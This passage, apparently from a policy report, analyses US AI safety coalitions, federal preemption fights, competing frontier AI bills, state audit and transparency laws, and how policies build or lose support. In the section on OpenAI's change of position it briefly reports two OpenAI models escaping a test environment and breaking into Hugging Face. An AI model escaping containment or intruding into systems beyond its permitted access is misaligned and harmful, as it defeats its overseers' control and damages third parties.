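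A leading company could gain more from preemption. If it expects strict laws in several large states, it may support a mild federal safety law to override them. Safety advocates would then supply the moral argument for a law that reduced the company's obligations. The clauses a company insists on, and those it is willing to lose, are better evidence of whether it is a bootlegger in this sense than its general support for "regulation".

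### The camps in American AI politics

Policy core beliefs include views on how much government should control companies and which level of government should do it. People in AI politics often agree that someone should regulate AI but disagree on both questions.

General support for regulating AI is a poor guide to choosing allies, as European evidence shows. *AI regulation in the European Union* (Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith, 2024) analysed submissions to public consultations on what became the EU's AI Act. Every type of organisation expressed concern about AI and supported some form of regulation. Companies were less worried and wanted looser rules, and the gap between them and other organisations was wider in countries with stronger AI industries. The study covers beliefs but not coordination, so it can identify possible coalitions but not show which ones existed. The consensus it found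 resembles the one Sabatier and Brasher found at Lake Tahoe before people's homes were at stake.

The table sorts the main American camps by their public positions, so the last column is a judgement.

| Camp | Main demand | Overriding state laws | Relation to AI safety groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI ethics and civil rights groups | Stop discrimination, surveillance and other present harms | Opposed | Coalition of convenience |
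| Child-safety groups | Protect minors from chatbots and sexual images | Opposed if it covers child-protection laws | Coalition of convenience, with Encode as a bridge |
| Unions | Protect jobs and give workers a say | Opposed | Coalition of convenience |
| Populist conservatives | Limit technology companies' power over families and workers | Divided | Mostly convenience, with some shared beliefs on testing |
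| Anthropic | Transparency and outside evaluation of frontier models | Accepts it for frontier laws | Shares the worry, disagrees on who may stop a model |

AI safety researchers and the groups that lobby for their proposals come closest to an advocacy coalition. They agree that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe and that companies should not be the only judges of their own models. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a Washington advocacy group, wants independent checks on whether developers meet set standards and a defined procedure for pausing or prohibiting a dangerous model. These demands concern who has authority over the companies, so the group would probably give them up last. The groups can also coordinate easily because many of them share funders and hire from the same fellowships.

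Civil rights groups and unions have worked together for decades on employment law, and both see AI mainly as something that employers, police forces and landlords already use against people. Some AI ethics researchers have openly opposed the safety camp. In 2023, when safety advocates called for a pause in training more powerful AI systems, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues, who had together written a well-known critique of language models, replied that the call focused on imaginary future risks and ignored the people companies were already harming.

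Part of that quarrel rests on the factual claim that talk of extinction distracts the public from present harms. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this claim in three survey experiments with 10,800 participants. Reading about existential risk made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms, which they ranked higher throughout. The two camps therefore need not compete for public concern, but they do compete for time in Congress, where a committee may pass only one AI bill in a session.

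The populist conservatives are harder to classify. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill in 2025 that would have required developers to submit advanced models to the Department of Energy for evaluation before release. That is close to the safety groups' core demand, and a few more legislators with the same view would make a real coalition possible. Others in this camp, including newer groups such as Humans First, care more about jobs, children and the power of large companies.

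Encode is the best example of an organisation that works in both camps. Besides its work on sexual images, it co-sponsored SB 1047, California's failed frontier safety bill. An organisation that has spent years on both subjects can tell when a child-safety bill would harm a frontier safety bill, and allies who know it from one campaign may trust it in the other. That trust doesn't mean they will share its view of frontier AI. SAG-AFTRA, the actors' union, also supported SB 1047, but its main AI campaign concerns the use of performers' voices and likenesses.

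### The vote that everyone could join

Preemption is a good test of these relationships because it threatens every camp. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. More than a hundred organisations, 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors objected.

Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, negotiated a five-year version of the moratorium with exceptions for child safety and for artists' voices and likenesses, then withdrew from the deal when critics said the exceptions were too weak. Her amendment to remove the moratorium passed 99 to 1 on 1 July.

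The senators agreed less than the lopsided vote suggests. Many of them had supported the moratorium until it was clearly going to lose, and the vote did not require anyone to endorse a particular rule for AI. Blackburn's office later published *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Section-by-Section*, an outline of a federal AI bill whose full title includes the goal of eliminating "Regulatory Interstate Chaos". The bill would place a duty of care on AI developers, a legal obligation to prevent and reduce foreseeable harm to users. So Blackburn, who led the successful attack on the moratorium, was open to a national rule with better terms.

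In the autumn, supporters of preemption tried and failed to attach it to the annual defence bill. President Trump then signed an executive order on 11 December 2025. He directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered burdensome. He also threatened some states' broadband funding and asked for a proposal that Congress could enact.

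An executive order does not repeal a state law. Courts decide whether a state law conflicts with the Constitution or a federal statute, and Congress had passed no general AI statute. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) has contested every federal move to preempt state laws since the order, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Opposing preemption is close to a core belief for EPIC because many of the privacy rules it defends are state laws.

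### The case for one national rule

Industry's argument for preemption deserves an answer on its merits. A company trains a model once and releases it everywhere, so a state that regulates training regulates it for the whole country. People in Ohio would live with the choices of a California legislature they didn't elect. If states wrote conflicting rules, a developer might be unable to obey them all. Small companies would find it hardest to keep track of fifty legislatures. The federal government also has the classified information needed to judge whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon.

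The White House makes a version of this argument in its framework for Congress, which calls AI development "an inherently interstate phenomenon" with consequences for foreign policy and national security (Biometric Update, *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*). Under the framework, states could still enforce general laws on fraud, consumer protection and child safety.

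The evidence that state laws form a burdensome patchwork is weaker for frontier safety than for AI in general. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares state bills with foreign rules and companies' own policies up to June 2026. The most demanding state proposals had failed, while modest ones that resembled what companies already did had become law. A company that met the strictest of several similar laws would usually satisfy the others. CSIS still sees these state experiments as a possible model for a federal law that would replace them and reduce companies' costs.

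The argument is stronger as a forecast, because state laws may differ more if more states pass them after the incidents of 2026. But the argument supports replacing state rules with an adequate federal rule, and the 2025 moratorium would have removed them without a federal replacement.

### The June draft

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft of the Great American AI Act. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that, in exchange for the freeze, the draft would have required twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind. It would also have strengthened and funded the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests models.

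In return, the draft would have overridden state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. State laws on the use of AI would have stayed in force, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026). California would have lost a law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data. Trahan's office described the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois as "federalized".

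Unions, consumer advocates and House Democrats attacked the draft within days. Safety groups attacked it too, although they stood to gain the most from it. The Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, called the draft the best attempt so far at a federal framework for frontier AI but still advised Congress not to pass it. It said a similar bill with narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers would be "an excellent first step". Unlike EPIC, the institute was open to a trade on better terms.

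Americans for Responsible Innovation ran advertisements against Trahan. In *The Flood*, Leicht writes that they left out the draft's safety provisions and emphasized preemption, which they linked to civil rights violations and school shootings. One ended with images of a vigil for dead children. Coalition research would lead us to expect this loss of clarity. The advertisements probably appealed to more voters than an explanation of third-party audits would have, but viewers would not have learned from them that the draft included such audits.

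Obernolte and Trahan revised the proposal over seven weeks and introduced it in July as the FRONTIER Act, with three sponsors from each party. The new bill kept the parts on frontier models and narrowed the preemption. Public Knowledge, a consumer group that works on technology policy, endorsed it, according to Capitol Releases. Its support is some evidence that groups outside the safety camp will consider a trade if they have to give up less. Americans for Responsible Innovation said the bill improved on the draft but still objected to the preemption and to the lack of any way for whistleblowers to report violations. The June draft had strong whistleblower protections, which the sponsors removed, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*.

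LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Meanwhile, in the Senate, Republican majority leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar negotiated a separate proposal. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarises a Reuters report that their plan included a duty of care for developers and a power to stop the release of unsafe models, and would have overridden state AI laws.

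### Anthropic as an ally

Anthropic has been more useful to safety groups than any other large AI company. In 2025 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly opposed the ten-year moratorium, and the company endorsed SB 53, California's frontier transparency law, before the governor signed it. Support from a leading developer made it harder for other companies to claim such rules were unworkable.

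In October 2026 Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been showing to legislators. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Outside evaluators would assess models for catastrophic risk, but they could certify themselves, so developers could choose whichever evaluator was cheapest and least demanding. The Commerce Department could stop a dangerous model only by persuading a federal court, which would decide the matter afresh. The draft would require the court to consider the harm that blocking the model might do to its developer, its users and the public, but not the harm from leaving it available.

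Like the July bill, Anthropic's draft would have overridden the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois while keeping child-safety laws. It went further than the bill in that it would also have prevented state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Nathan Calvin of Encode said it made him "viscerally angry". Anthropic's head of federal affairs replied that the preemption language was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. Hashim also praised parts of the draft, including the provisions on company security and on models that escape containment.

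Yandle's theory fits this draft fairly well, because Anthropic accepted duties that it mostly performs already and would have gained protection from stricter ones. Hashim partly accepts another explanation. The Trump administration had singled Anthropic out, and a company in that position might want a court to be able to check the Commerce Department's decisions even if it cared only about safety. Either motive would lead Anthropic to oppose the same clause.

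The draft should not have surprised Anthropic's allies, because Amodei had suggested in his 2025 article against the moratorium that a federal transparency standard could eventually replace state laws. Anthropic agrees with safety groups about the danger and about many technical measures, but it disagrees with them about who should be able to stop a model, which is a policy core belief. Safety groups can work with Anthropic on a security standard or against a moratorium, but they should not let it write the sections on enforcement. They also weaken their position with unions and populists if they look like Anthropic's representatives.

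### The November outlines

On 19 November 2026, just over two weeks after the midterm elections, Trahan published a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act. On the same day, the Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and the Utah Republican Celeste Maloy published an outline of the SAFE AI Act. Jacobs called the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling" for the states (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Maloy said it left room for Utah to set its own safeguards.

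By 4 December the SAFE sponsors had released a discussion draft, and Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, had introduced the MONITOR Act. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that none of the three proposals would override stronger state laws.

| Proposal | Stronger state frontier laws | Who checks the models | Republican sponsors |
|---|---|---|---|
| June draft | Overridden for three years | Independent auditors | 1 |
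| July FRONTIER Act | Overridden | Independent auditors | 3 |
| Revised FRONTIER Act | Kept | Independent organisations | None formally |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Kept | Government evaluators inside companies | 1 |
| MONITOR Act | Kept | Independent organisations, with approval before release | None |

The SAFE draft goes furthest. It would let the Commerce Secretary block a release, make developers liable for some unintended actions of their models, and allow CAISI to limit how fast a company's models improve. Hashim and colleagues think that last power would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. But most of the measures would start 18 months after enactment, which would be December 2028 if the bill became law in June 2027.

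### Did waiting pay?

Leicht predicted that safety groups would regret joining the alliance against preemption. In *A Preemption Deal Worth Making* (autumn 2025), he argued that child-safety groups and unions had opposed the moratorium because it threatened laws that each of them favoured. He expected them to make no sacrifices for rules on frontier models, and to drop a safety clause if it became an obstacle late in the negotiations. He therefore wanted safety groups to accept some preemption quickly in exchange for narrow frontier rules, before other AI issues crowded them out. In *The Flood* (July 2026), he added that the alliance was too broad to switch from blocking bills to negotiating them.

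The November and December drafts are evidence against part of this. Leicht doubted that warning shots would make frontier safety a prominent issue, and expected less opportunity after the midterms. Instead, legislators offered stricter rules and stopped asking for preemption. A safety group that had accepted the June terms would have given up state laws for a weaker federal one.

Waiting may have had little to do with the improvement. The break-ins by AI models, Coxon's resignation and the Democrats' midterm victory all came after the June draft. Safety groups could not have known in June that all this would happen, so their refusal may have been a bad decision that turned out well. They could also argue that they waited because they expected attention to grow.

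Leicht's narrower claim still holds. The terms improved because legislators wrote new drafts, and nothing in the public record shows unions or child-safety groups bargaining for the clauses on testing. The number of Republican sponsors also fell when legislators removed preemption. Trahan says she is still talking to Obernolte, but he has not formally joined the revised bill. Democrats will control Congress from January, but a bill will still need 60 votes in the Senate and the president's signature. Hashim and colleagues note that MONITOR's approval requirement would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does, so the president may be more willing to sign than one would expect from the sponsor lists.

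The disagreement is about the relative chances of passing a mild law and a strict one. Suppose the mild law is worth 4 units of safety and the strict one 10. Holding out for the strict law is better if its chance of passing is more than 40 percent of the mild law's chance. If the mild law had a 20 percent chance, the strict one would need more than 8 percent. Leicht himself thought the June draft probably would not have passed, which reduces the expected loss from refusing it. Delay increases that loss, since neither law protects anyone until it takes effect.

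The alliance can show that it can do more than block bills only by getting one enacted. The test will probably be an offer of Republican votes in return for overriding the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois while leaving child-safety, consumer and employment laws alone. The July bill and Anthropic's draft both moved in this direction, and the White House framework protects several of the same laws. Child-safety groups and unions would lose little by accepting, and the AI safety groups would learn which of their allies were willing to risk the bill's failure by insisting on a clause on testing models.

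Before negotiators start cutting the bill, a safety group can get some idea of which allies will defend its priorities. It can ask each ally to sign a public letter supporting one specific provision, such as government testing before release, and offer to sign one for the ally's main demand in return. An organisation that refuses can still be a good partner against the next moratorium, but the safety group should not count on its help in those negotiations.

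## Why some policies last

If Congress passed a law on testing AI models, a later Congress could repeal it after the coalition behind it had broken up. The law's survival would then depend partly on who had come to rely on it. Political scientists use the term "policy feedback" for the ways a policy, once adopted, strengthens or weakens its own political support.

Feedback can work through resources or interpretation. A policy gives some people money, jobs or legal powers and takes them from others. People also draw conclusions about whether it works and whom it serves. Either kind of feedback can help or hurt the policy.

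Patashnik and Zelizer (2013) discuss the early years of Social Security in *The Struggle to Remake Politics*. Workers began paying the payroll tax in 1937, but Congress had put off retirement benefits until 1942. The program's supporters worried that it would not survive years of collecting taxes without paying pensions. Congress moved the first payments up to 1940 and later made benefits more generous, and older Americans eventually became the most politically active age group.

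The Medicare Catastrophic Coverage Act of 1988 did not last. It added drug coverage for older people, and the richest of them had to pay up to $800 extra. Opponents falsely claimed that everyone would pay the maximum. Support collapsed even among the poorer people who stood to gain most, and Congress repealed the law about a year later.

Scholars have mostly studied policies that built their own support, so the literature has the same selection problem as histories of successful fields. Research that Patashnik and Zelizer cite gives a rough base rate for federal spending programs. In its first ten years, a program has about a 1 percent chance of ending each year, so about 90 percent survive the decade. The risk rises when the party balance in Congress has changed since the program was created. But spending programs pay people, while a safety rule mostly imposes duties, so a safety rule is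 probably less likely to last.

### German energy, 1983 to 2013

Schmid and colleagues chose Germany as an extreme case of a government changing a technology that then changed politics. They collected 3,387 articles on energy policy from the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung*, a national newspaper, published during the 1983–87, 1998–2002 and 2009–13 parliamentary terms. One researcher coded each statement in favour of coal, nuclear power or renewables, and another checked the coding. This gave 3,900 statements by 288 actors, including parties, companies and associations.

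They then drew a network for each term, linking each actor to every technology it had supported. Actors that supported the same technology cluster around it, so a reader can see a coalition grow or shrink from one term to the next. To find out why actors had moved, the researchers read 30 parliamentary debates and looked for the reasons speakers gave.

In the 1980s, most actors in German energy policy supported coal, nuclear power or both, and few supported renewables. A 1990 law and a stronger one in 2000 then guaranteed payments to anyone who fed renewable electricity into the grid. From 2000, the payment was a fixed amount that depended on the technology, not on the market price of electricity. Renewable capacity rose from about 7 gigawatts in 2000 to 85 in 2015. By 2009–13, the renewables coalition was the largest of the three, and the other two had shrunk.

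Schmid and colleagues explain the change by four kinds of movement.

| Movement | German example | What drove it |
|---|---|---|
| Disappearance | Siemens, which had built all 17 German nuclear power plants, left the reactor business in 2011 | Lost resources |
| Appearance | Naturstrom and other new renewable energy firms | New resources |
| Dissociation | The Social Democrats turned against nuclear power | Discouraging experience |
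| Association | The Christian Democrats began to support renewables | Encouraging experience |

The Christian Democrats are the most interesting case because they had not designed the policy for themselves. In the 1980s they argued that the failure of Growian, a publicly funded wind turbine, showed that renewables could never replace other sources. By 2009–13 their members of parliament were citing falling costs, new jobs and renewables' growing share of the electricity supply. This shift began before the 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident, so the accident can't have caused it. The Social Democrats' doubts about nuclear power also began before Chernobyl, partly because reactors competed with coal, an important constituency for the party.

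The growing coalition also defended its gains. When a conservative government planned to slow the closure of nuclear plants, the Social Democrats objected partly because those plants would compete with renewables.

The study has large gaps, most of which Schmid and colleagues acknowledge. They can't say how much the subsidies mattered compared with public opinion, accidents or party politics. They measured what actors said but not whether they worked together, which the definition of an advocacy coalition also requires. The groups in their networks are also blurred. A standard score for how clearly a network divides into groups was 0.135, 0.244 and 0.085 for the three terms, and researchers usually want about 0.4. Schmid and colleagues reply that they were tracking change and did not need sharp boundaries. The very low last score fits their account, since the camps should overlap once many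 supporters of coal and nuclear power also praise renewables. Because the study covers a single extreme case, it can show how feedback works but not how often it occurs.

### Airlines, taxes and banks

In *Reforms at Risk* (2008), Patashnik asked why some celebrated American reforms lasted and others eroded. He concluded that the lasting ones had destroyed the policy subsystems they replaced.

Until 1978 the Civil Aeronautics Board protected airlines from competition. When Congress deregulated the industry, it also set a date for abolishing the board. Airlines reorganised to compete, and those that couldn't merged or went bankrupt. Anyone who wanted the old system back would have had to rebuild the regulator and persuade companies that had spent heavily adapting to competition.

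The Tax Reform Act of 1986 removed many special exemptions to make lower tax rates possible. But Congress kept its old procedures for passing tax bills, so lobbyists could return each year and ask for one exemption at a time. Taxpayers in general had gained from the reform, but few had gained enough to make them watch the tax committees. The reform's supporters didn't defend it either. George H. W. Bush, who was vice president when it passed, asked for new corporate tax breaks as president.

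Federal purchasing rules fall between the two. Reforms in the 1990s made it easier for agencies to buy technology, and civil servants and new suppliers supported them. Kelman (2008), in *How to sustain reforms*, reports Patashnik's mixed verdict: the reforms closed one forum where losing bidders could contest a contract, but the old interest groups survived, including the lawyers who made a living from such protests. According to a summary of Patashnik's book by the IBM Center for The Business of Government, good administration did not determine whether the reforms would last.

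Opponents can defeat a law without repealing it. Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act in 2010 to prevent another financial crash, and left much of the detail to regulators. By September 2013, regulators had missed 61 percent of the 280 deadlines that had passed. Republicans in Congress held down the regulators' budgets, which few voters would notice. Patashnik and Zelizer thought the banks preferred a weak version of the law to its repeal, because some government oversight gave them cover. A large AI company might prefer a weak safety law to its repeal for the same reason.

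### Who would lose if the AI rules disappeared

These cases suggest testing an AI policy by asking who would lose if it were repealed and whether they would organise to oppose the repeal. The third column of the table and any forecasts based on it are judgements.

| Policy | Status in early December 2026 | Who would lose from repeal | Who could end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biden's executive order of 2023 | Revoked January 2025 | Hardly anyone | A president alone |
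| California's SB 1047 | Vetoed September 2024 | Nobody, as it never took effect | – |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | State officials, outside researchers | Legislature and governor, or Congress |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect January 2027 | A new state office | Legislature and governor, or Congress |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Starts January 2027, audits in 2028 | Auditors, once companies hire them | Legislature and governor, or Congress |
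| CAISI, the federal testing centre | Operating | Security officials, companies that use its tests | The Commerce Department |
| EU AI Act | Partly in force, some duties postponed | Regulators, testing firms, companies that have complied | EU governments and Parliament |

President Biden's executive order on AI told developers to report very large training runs and the results of their safety tests to the government. The Commerce Department proposed a rule for regular reports in September 2024 but never finished it. No company had built a business on the order, and Republicans saw it as a Democratic project. President Trump revoked it on his first day in office, less than 15 months after Biden signed it.

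Two things outlasted Biden's executive order on AI. One is CAISI, which began as his administration's AI safety institute. It probably survived because companies wanted one place in government to deal with and security officials wanted to know what the models could do. But it still rests on a department's decision, and it would be safer with its own statute and budget, which some of the pending federal bills would provide. The other is the order's reporting threshold for language models, 10²⁶ computing operations, which reappears in the laws of California, New York and Illinois.

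California's SB 1047 would have gone further than any of these laws. According to a California Assembly analysis, it would have required developers to have safety plans and a way to shut a model down before training it, and to get outside audits before releasing it. The bill would also have created a state Board of Frontier Models. According to Lawfare, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, then convened experts whose report led to SB 53. SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and to report serious incidents to the state.

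SB 53 costs companies little, so they have little reason to fight for its repeal. But nobody makes money from it, and its defenders are mostly officials and researchers, some of whom move between institutions. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment guide to implementing the law led by Scott Singer, lists where its contributors went afterwards. One is now at the California emergency office that receives the law's incident reports, two are at Coefficient Giving, and one is at Anthropic. Safety funders hope for this kind of staffing, but it also means that a small circle of people writes the law, advises on it and carries it out.

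New York's RAISE Act resembles SB 53 but sets a shorter deadline, 72 hours, for reporting incidents. The state opened its registration website on 10 November, and *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (Chip Dispatch, 2026) reports fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A week later, the attorney general announced an enforcement unit (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026). The office that runs the registry made its first full-time hire only in September (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026). New York is also spending $55 million on an AI research centre at Binghamton University, but the centre could continue without the RAISE Act, so its staff would have no special reason to defend the law.

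Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) points out that the law's incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law. Secrecy may encourage companies to report more fully, but it also weakens interpretive feedback, because voters can't value a warning system if they never see its warnings.

The European Union's AI Act has the broadest set of potential defenders, since it applies to many industries in 27 countries, but legislators postponed its duties for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, before they took effect. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The first group of duties had been due in August 2026. Officials postponed them because the technical standards that companies needed were late. But companies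 that had prepared on time gained nothing by it, and the others learned that waiting can work to their advantage, which makes the new dates less credible. The same amendment added a ban on AI "nudification" apps, which took effect on 2 December 2026. Those apps have obvious victims with a reason to defend the ban, while few people know that they would benefit from the high-risk rules.

### OpenAI changes its mind

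In August 2026 OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed. According to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin 2026), two OpenAI models had escaped a test environment in July and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The state's disclosure rules did not cover the incident, but OpenAI disclosed it voluntarily. OpenAI wanted the law to cover models still in training or under evaluation.

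This looks like the association Schmid and colleagues saw among the Christian Democrats, but the mechanism was different. German conservatives changed their minds because the policy seemed to be working, whereas OpenAI changed its position after an event exposed a gap in the law and embarrassed the company. It may also have wanted its rivals to have the same duties. Its request came ten days before the legislative session ended, which left little time to act on it. A month later, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026), leading AI executives met President Trump and endorsed a federal approach that favoured self-regulation. So a company that asks a state for a stricter law in August may not defend that law against Congress the following year.

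### Outside audits, from one bill to the next

Mandatory outside audits are the part of these laws most likely to create organised defenders, because auditors are paid to carry them out. They have been proposed repeatedly since the idea first failed.

SB 1047 would have required audits, but it failed in 2024. The experts Newsom then appointed wrote in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) that transparency was not enough without independent verification, and cited tobacco companies, which had misled the public despite the evidence. SB 53 nevertheless passed without an audit requirement. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reported that legislators had weakened the bill after the technology industry lobbied them. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) quoted the experts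 to criticize the law and warned that the state might be able to enforce it only in fairly egregious cases.

New York's legislature passed an audit requirement in the RAISE Act, then dropped it after months of negotiation strongly influenced by industry, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). Illinois kept its version. Much of the technology industry lobbied hard against the Illinois bill, but Anthropic and OpenAI did not. It passed 52 to 5 in the Senate and 110 to 0 in the House (Tech Jacks Solutions, 2026). Those margins are encouraging because laws that pass over more opposition tend to be amended more often.

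The Illinois law, signed on 6 July 2026, requires each large developer to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) explains that the auditor checks whether the developer has complied and describes every deviation. The developer must publish a redacted version of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it. The state may also charge large developers for the cost of running the law. This gives Illinois an advantage over the regulators who enforced Dodd-Frank, whose budgets hostile legislators could restrict.

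After Illinois acted, California passed SB 813 and AB 1405, which set up a system of state-recognised AI auditors. Connecticut and Virginia have similar laws. Another new California law requires independent child-safety audits of companion chatbots.

Resource feedback has hardly begun. Auditors of frontier models are scarce, and Illinois's audit requirement gives people a reason to start firms and train staff. These firms would lose their main customers if the state repealed the requirement, so they would probably lobby to keep it and extend it to other states. But few companies are large enough for the law to apply. If six of them each paid $5 million a year, the audit industry would earn $30 million, too little to gain the kind of influence German wind and solar firms acquired. The chatbot audits and California's wider system may matter more, because they could support a much larger profession.

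The part of the law that would create defenders also starts a year after the rest, as Social Security's benefits started years after its taxes, so if a federal override came in 2027, almost no auditors would have a business to lose.

Interpretive feedback will start with the first published reports. A report of a serious failure caught before anyone was hurt would be a good argument for audits. If a developer passes its audit and then has an accident, opponents will say that audits are useless, and supporters will say that the auditors were too lenient. The supporters may be right, because the developer chooses and pays the auditor, who will want the work again next year. Auditors would have a stronger interest in keeping the requirement than in making it strict. An AI safety group could therefore win a durable law that auditors would defend but that did little to prevent a catastrophe.

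### The risk of locking in mistakes

Critics of early regulation see a risk in policies that last, because policymakers who act before they understand a technology may entrench rules that don't work. *Trust but Verify* calls the choice between this risk and acting too late an "evidence dilemma". When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he similarly argued that it did not suit the pace of technological change.

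The threshold of 10²⁶ operations in the three state laws could become outdated. If the computing power needed to reach a given ability halves every year, a model that took 10²⁶ operations to train in 2025 would take about 1.25 × 10²⁵ in 2028. It would be just as capable, but at an eighth of the threshold it would fall outside all three laws. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* argues that the value of SB 53 depends partly on whether the state keeps updating its definition of a frontier model.

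Imitation makes such mistakes harder to correct. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the California, New York and Illinois laws as using the same core template. The shared template helps the laws last, because a company that complies with one has done most of the work of complying with the others, but it also copies their flaws. New York counts loss of control over a model as a reportable incident if it causes death or injury, so a break-in that hurts nobody, like the one at Hugging Face, might go unreported there as well.

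One reply is to keep technical detail out of the law. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) recommends starting with mandatory transparency because the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can. Under all three laws, developers write their own safety frameworks and can revise them as methods improve. Illinois requires a company to publish and justify important changes within 30 days. But a company under commercial pressure can also weaken its framework, and even a poor justification could meet the Illinois requirement.

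Legislators can also require regular reviews. SB 53 requires California's technology department to recommend changes to the law's main definitions every year, starting by January 2027. The department can only recommend changes, so an outdated definition stays until legislators act.

A sunset clause ends a law on a fixed date unless legislators renew it, which would force them to decide whether to keep the law. This would hurt AI safety groups, because a single ally with veto power could protect a permanent law, while a single hostile committee chair could let an expiring one lapse by doing nothing. Congress used a sunset clause well in 1978 because it applied to the old regulator and not to the reform. In AI policy, sunset clauses may work best for specific numbers. For example, the computing threshold could expire every two years, requiring a regulator to set a new one, while the rest of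 the law stays in force.

So far, AI rules have been much more likely to disappear or weaken than to become entrenched. One president revoked another's order, New York lost its audits, and the EU postponed duties that had never applied. But this is only a few years of evidence, and entrenchment takes longer because the people who depend on a rule have to organise first. It will be a more serious worry in the 2030s if audits become a large business.

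Before the first audits begin, Illinois could reduce that risk by giving a state body an explicit right to see the unredacted reports. DLA Piper (2026) notes that the law gives no state body this right, although companies must keep the reports for as long as they deploy the model and for five years afterwards. Without it, officials who review the audit rule will have to judge it from reports that the companies have already redacted. The change would take one sentence, and it will be easier to pass before auditors and companies get used to keeping the full reports to themselves.

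## Backlash and how it is organised

A new policy often prompts its opponents to organise before it has any defenders. Independent auditors of AI models, for example, will hardly exist as an industry before 2028, but the companies they will audit already have lawyers, lobbyists and allies in government. Opponents may also attack the advocates themselves, as critics of AI safety groups have done since 2023.

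### Three things called backlash

Journalists use "backlash" for three kinds of resistance, and the 2010 health reform faced all of them. The first is ordinary opposition through the normal channels. No Republican in Congress voted for the final bill, and the party campaigned against it that autumn.

Public opinion can also drift against whatever policy is in force. In 2006, according to Gallup, 69 percent of Americans thought the federal government should make sure everyone had health coverage. By 2013 only 42 percent did, and within a few years the figure was above half again. The political scientist Christopher Wlezien explained such swings in *The Public as Thermostat* (1995) with a simple model:

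R = P* − P

The amount of additional policy people ask for (R) is the gap between the amount they want (P*) and the amount they have (P). If voters want regulation at 60 on a scale of 100 and have 20, they will ask for 40 points more. If a new law raises the level to 50, they will ask for only 10 more, even though they want the same level as before. Most Americans now say AI is developing too fast, and the federal government has done little about it. A strict law would probably reduce that majority, and opponents would cite the drop as proof that the public had turned against safety.

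Countermobilization is organised action by opponents in response to a group's success or a perceived threat. The Tea Party, a conservative movement that grew to roughly a thousand local groups from 2009, packed legislators' public meetings on the health care bill and later helped unseat Republicans it thought too soft. A safety group may not need to do anything if its poll numbers fall after a victory, but it should worry more if its opponents start hiring staff.

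### What provokes countermobilization

In *Countermobilization* (2023), Eric Patashnik traces backlash to the policies themselves. He argues that a policy provokes organised resistance when it imposes losses, overreaches, or disturbs arrangements to which people are strongly attached. Polarised parties make this worse, because the losers can find a party ready to take up their complaint. The Affordable Care Act, one of his cases, imposed losses in late 2013, when insurers cancelled several million policies that didn't meet its standards. President Obama had promised that people who liked their plans could keep them.

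By this reasoning, a law on testing frontier models should provoke a few rich companies and hardly anyone else, since ordinary users would lose nothing they could see. They would notice if a model they already use were withdrawn. In August 2025 OpenAI removed GPT-4o, a popular older model, when it released GPT-5, and so many users complained that it brought GPT-4o back for paying customers within days. Rules that apply before release therefore probably carry less risk of mass backlash than rules that take a product away.

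The theory explains backlash better than it predicts it. Almost every important policy imposes losses on someone, and people tend to call a policy an overreach only after resistance appears.

### Utilities and clean energy

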